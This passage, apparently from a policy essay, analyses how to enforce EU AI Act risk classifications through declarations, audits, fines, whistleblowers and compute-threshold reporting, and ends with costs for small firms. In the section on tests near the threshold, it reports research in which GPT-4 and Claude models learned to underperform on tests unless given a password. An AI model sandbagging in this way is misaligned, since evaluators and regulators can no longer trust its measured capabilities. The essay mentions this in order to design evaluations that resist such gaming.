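or 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Auditing 200 declarations would cut the margin to between five and six points.

Each false declaration has a 5% chance of detection. If it saves the provider €30,000, the break-even formula requires a fine above

€30,000 × 0.95 / 0.05 = €570,000,

which is 19 times the saving. If auditors recognise only four false declarations in five, the chance of detection falls to 4% and the fine has to exceed €720,000. Auditors can also wrongly reject honest declarations. If they do so 5% of the time, the 50 audits produce two wrong findings along with eight correct ones, so providers need a right of appeal.

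Audits aimed at suspicious declarations catch many more offenders. Suppose the authority compares declarations with advertising and customers' privacy assessments and flags 100 declarations, 60 of which are false. It adds 50 audits chosen at random from the flagged group. Suppose also that each false declaration has a 20% chance of being reported by an insider with enough evidence to prove it false.

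| Checks | False declarations found | Fine needed to deter a flagged provider | Fine needed to deter an unflagged provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random audits | 10 | €570,000 | €570,000 |
| Plus 50 targeted audits | About 38 | About €27,000 | €570,000 |
| Plus whistleblowers | About 71 | About €18,000 | €95,000 |

Targeted audits deter providers whose documents contradict each other, but do nothing about a careful liar whose documents are consistent. A whistleblower can expose the careful liar because employees know what the product does. The authority should keep the random audits to estimate the overall rate of false classifications.

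The AI Act caps the fine for a small company with €2 million in turnover at €60,000. At that level, random audits alone would have to cover a third of all declarations. If random audits covered 5%, whistleblowers would have to expose about 30% of false declarations. Raising the cap to €570,000 would allow a fine of more than a quarter of the company's turnover, which could put it out of business. For companies this small, much of the deterrence probably has to come from the threat of having to withdraw the product.

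### Mistakes and concealment

A provider that described its system accurately but misapplied the law would get 90 days to comply. If it reported the mistake itself, it would pay nothing more. If an audit found the mistake first, the provider would also pay the amount it had saved, so that waiting for an audit would cost more than reporting the mistake.

A calculating provider could try to pass as an honest one, since paying back the saving is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely. But to qualify for this leniency, it would have to publish the facts that show its label is wrong. The leniency is safe only if enough competitors, journalists and inspectors read those facts.

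A provider that hid or invented facts would get no reduction for prompt correction and would pay a multiple of what it saved, with the multiple based on the detection rate. The authority would also name the provider publicly. The European Parliament and Council already require the AI Office to publish its non-compliance decisions, including the names of the parties, though that office supervises only some systems.

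A provider should lose the exemption if evidence is missing, but the missing evidence doesn't prove concealment unless the provider deleted records or deliberately avoided keeping them.

### The CV-ranking tool

Of the three cases, the CV-ranking tool suits the design best. It fails the profiling condition because it scores applicants, so an authority could end its assessment there.

The company would still assess its own compliance, so a correct label wouldn't lead to an outside inspection. But the company would have to keep the extensive technical documentation that *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes, so an authority would have more to examine.

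If the company relaunched the tool as "document search for business", a presumption that covered only stated uses would not apply. The design also lets evidence of actual use trigger the presumption. If an authority showed that a substantial share of customers ranked applicants with the software, the company would have to file a declaration, prevent that use or accept the high-risk duties. Legislators would have to approve this change, since the AI Act now relies on intended purpose. They would also have to define "substantial", and companies would then dispute how to count those customers.

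The design is too broad when a harmless provider lacks evidence of how its product is used. A two-person firm, for example, might make a program that converts CVs into a common format. The program neither ranks nor profiles anyone, but customers run it on their own computers and the firm receives no usage data, so it can't prove how they use it. It could survey them, but they would have a reason to give whatever answer spared them extra duties. If a program can't produce a score or a ranking, the authority should probably accept a technical demonstration of that instead of proof of use.

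### A model just below the compute threshold

The 70-billion-parameter model with trimmed training data takes 9.66 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the European threshold of 10^25. The three conditions don't apply to it because it has no listed use and makes no decisions about people. Only the declaration, rulings, audits and reclassification still apply.

The design would require any developer above, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP to report its estimate, its method and the possible error. The presumption would apply if the upper end of the range crossed the threshold. With a 30% error, an estimate of 9.66 × 10^24 would have an upper limit of 1.26 × 10^25, so the model would be covered. An honest developer with the same estimate could avoid the presumption by keeping better records, since a 3% error would put the upper limit at 9.95 × 10^24.

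This rule would also reduce a problem that Yew and colleagues describe. Developers can spread training across many devices, some of them inaccessible, which makes the total hard to measure and gives them an excuse for not knowing that they crossed the threshold. Counting missing records against the developer would remove that excuse.

But under this rule, a developer with a 30% error would now aim to stay below 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and some models near that figure would be far from dangerous. The presumption should be easier to rebut between that figure and the threshold than above the threshold, perhaps through independent tests that show the model is well behind the frontier.

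Developers can game those tests as well. Yew and colleagues expect some to choose benchmarks that make their models look weak, rather than strong as is usual. They also describe research in which GPT-4 and Claude models learned to underperform on a test unless the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen's "defeat devices" similarly lowered a car's emissions during official tests. The evaluator should therefore choose the tests, keep some secret and have enough access to try further training, which can sometimes bring out hidden abilities.

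The design fails if a developer publishes the model's parameters and an authority reclassifies the model a month later. A 90-day correction period doesn't help, because the developer can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers of open models would need to settle a doubtful classification before release, so this is one of the few cases where compulsory advance rulings seem worth the delay.

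### A general assistant that customers use for hiring

The hardest case is an assistant that writes emails, summarises documents and, if a manager pastes in 40 CVs, ranks the applicants. Suppose 100,000 businesses use it and 2,000 of them rank applicants with it. Classifying the whole assistant as high-risk would regulate ordinary office work at 98,000 businesses in order to cover hiring at the other 2,000, but ignoring the hiring use would leave applicants to those 2,000 businesses without protection.

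A 2026 change to the AI Act offers a partial model. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a provider can break this rule without intending its system to make such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's examples of safeguards include refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection.

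Under this design, the assistant's maker could either take reasonable steps to stop the assistant from ranking job applicants or offer a separate hiring function that met the high-risk requirements. Everything else would stay in the lighter category. An employer that worked around the restrictions would take on the provider's duties, as Article 25 already requires in many such cases.

Unlike a filter against non-consensual intimate images, which blocks little of value, a filter against ranking job applicants could block a lot of useful work. Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day and 5,000 of them ask it to rank applicants. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 4,500 requests to rank applicants and 9,950 legitimate requests, such as ranking suppliers or drafting interview questions. More than two-thirds of the blocked requests would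 be legitimate.

Checking actual use also means looking at what customers do, which could require the maker to analyse confidential conversations containing applicants' personal data. That would intrude on the privacy of the people the check is meant to protect. Automated counts that keep no text would reduce the intrusion. If the customer runs the model on its own servers, the maker cannot see how it is used, and the authority has to rely on the employer.

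The design works least well in this case. It can make the maker responsible for a use the maker knows about and could prevent, but it can't reliably detect the manager who pastes in 40 CVs once a year.

### Where the comparison with workers breaks down

Davidov's proposal depends partly on the worker, who can compare the employer's answers with her own working day. A rejected applicant can't do this. As Yusifli explains, the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives about high-risk systems, and deployers must also notify other people subject to them. Neither duty covers a system that isn't high-risk, so when a provider wrongly declares its tool exempt, workers and applicants lose the notices that might have led them to complain.

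An employer that uses software to sort applications should therefore tell every applicant that it does so, whatever the software's category, and give the number of the provider's declaration. Most applicants would ignore the notice, but a union or an equality body might not. The European Parliament and Council gave public bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to documents through the market surveillance authority. A body with 30 complaints about the same tool could notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

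Software also changes faster than most jobs. A driver notices when her company starts fixing her hours, but an update can turn a searchable CV database into a ranking tool without any applicant knowing. Adding a function that scores or ranks people should automatically require a new declaration. For smaller updates, the provider could rerun a fixed set of test cases and report large changes in the results. The authority could keep a second set that the provider has never seen.

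The third difference is that a court classifying a driver looks mainly at work she has already done, while an authority classifying a new AI model may have to judge abilities that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's declaration about its own threshold relied on expectations about such abilities. Gasiola and colleagues note that some of the most serious events are too rare, or too far in the future, for anyone to measure their probability. They argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator considers how bad the harm would be before considering how likely it is.

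An authority could use that approach to decide which declarations to audit most often, but not to predict what a model will be able to do next year. Declarations should therefore expire, perhaps after one year for models and three for systems with a narrow use. They should expire even if the provider has changed nothing, because a model can become more useful or more dangerous when somebody else builds a better tool for it.

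### Staff, cost and small firms

This design needs far fewer officials than approving every exemption would. Suppose an audit takes ten working days, a ruling takes three and an official works 200 days a year. A hundred audits and 300 rulings would need about ten officials, while auditing all 1,000 declarations before the first sale would need 50. Critics could still reasonably say that regulators don't have the staff. The European Parliament and Council named the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

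An authority with only two officials could audit 40 declarations a year and estimate the share of all declarations that are false to within about 12 percentage points, but it would have to issue rulings slowly or not at all. If it missed a deadline, its silence should not count as approval, but a provider that had disclosed the facts accurately should not pay a penalty for the wait.

Some of this would be possible without a new law. Under Article 80, an authority needs a reason to doubt a declaration before investigating it, so audits couldn't be fully random. But the authority could request 50 written assessments at random and investigate those with weak reasoning. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission must delete an exception in Article 6(3) if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. If the investigations showed that most false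 declarations relied on the exception for preparatory tasks, the Commission would have a strong case for removing it.

Honest providers would pay for much of the system. Suppose the proof costs each provider €3,000 and an audit takes up €5,000 of its staff's time. The 800 honest providers would spend about €2.7 million, and ten officials might cost another €800,000. If the design prevented half of the 200 false declarations, the cost would be about €35,000 for each one prevented. For a tool that ranks 20,000 applicants a year, that is €1.75 per applicant, which seems a fair price if the high-risk duties do any good. The case is much weaker for a tool that ranks 200 applicants a year, where the cost is €175 per applicant.

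Small firms have the strongest complaint, because €3,000 matters more to a company of two people than to one of 2,000. Davidov argues that official reassurance could make some clients more willing to hire small contractors. A binding ruling might similarly help a small software company sell to a supermarket chain that would otherwise trust only a supplier with a legal department. The authority could give small firms free rulings and answer their requests first. The European Parliament and Council already give smaller companies priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision.

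A two-person company can sell a tool that ranks as many applicants as a large competitor's, and a large competitor could set up a small company to qualify for an exemption. These are reasons not to exempt small firms altogether, even though doing so would be simpler.
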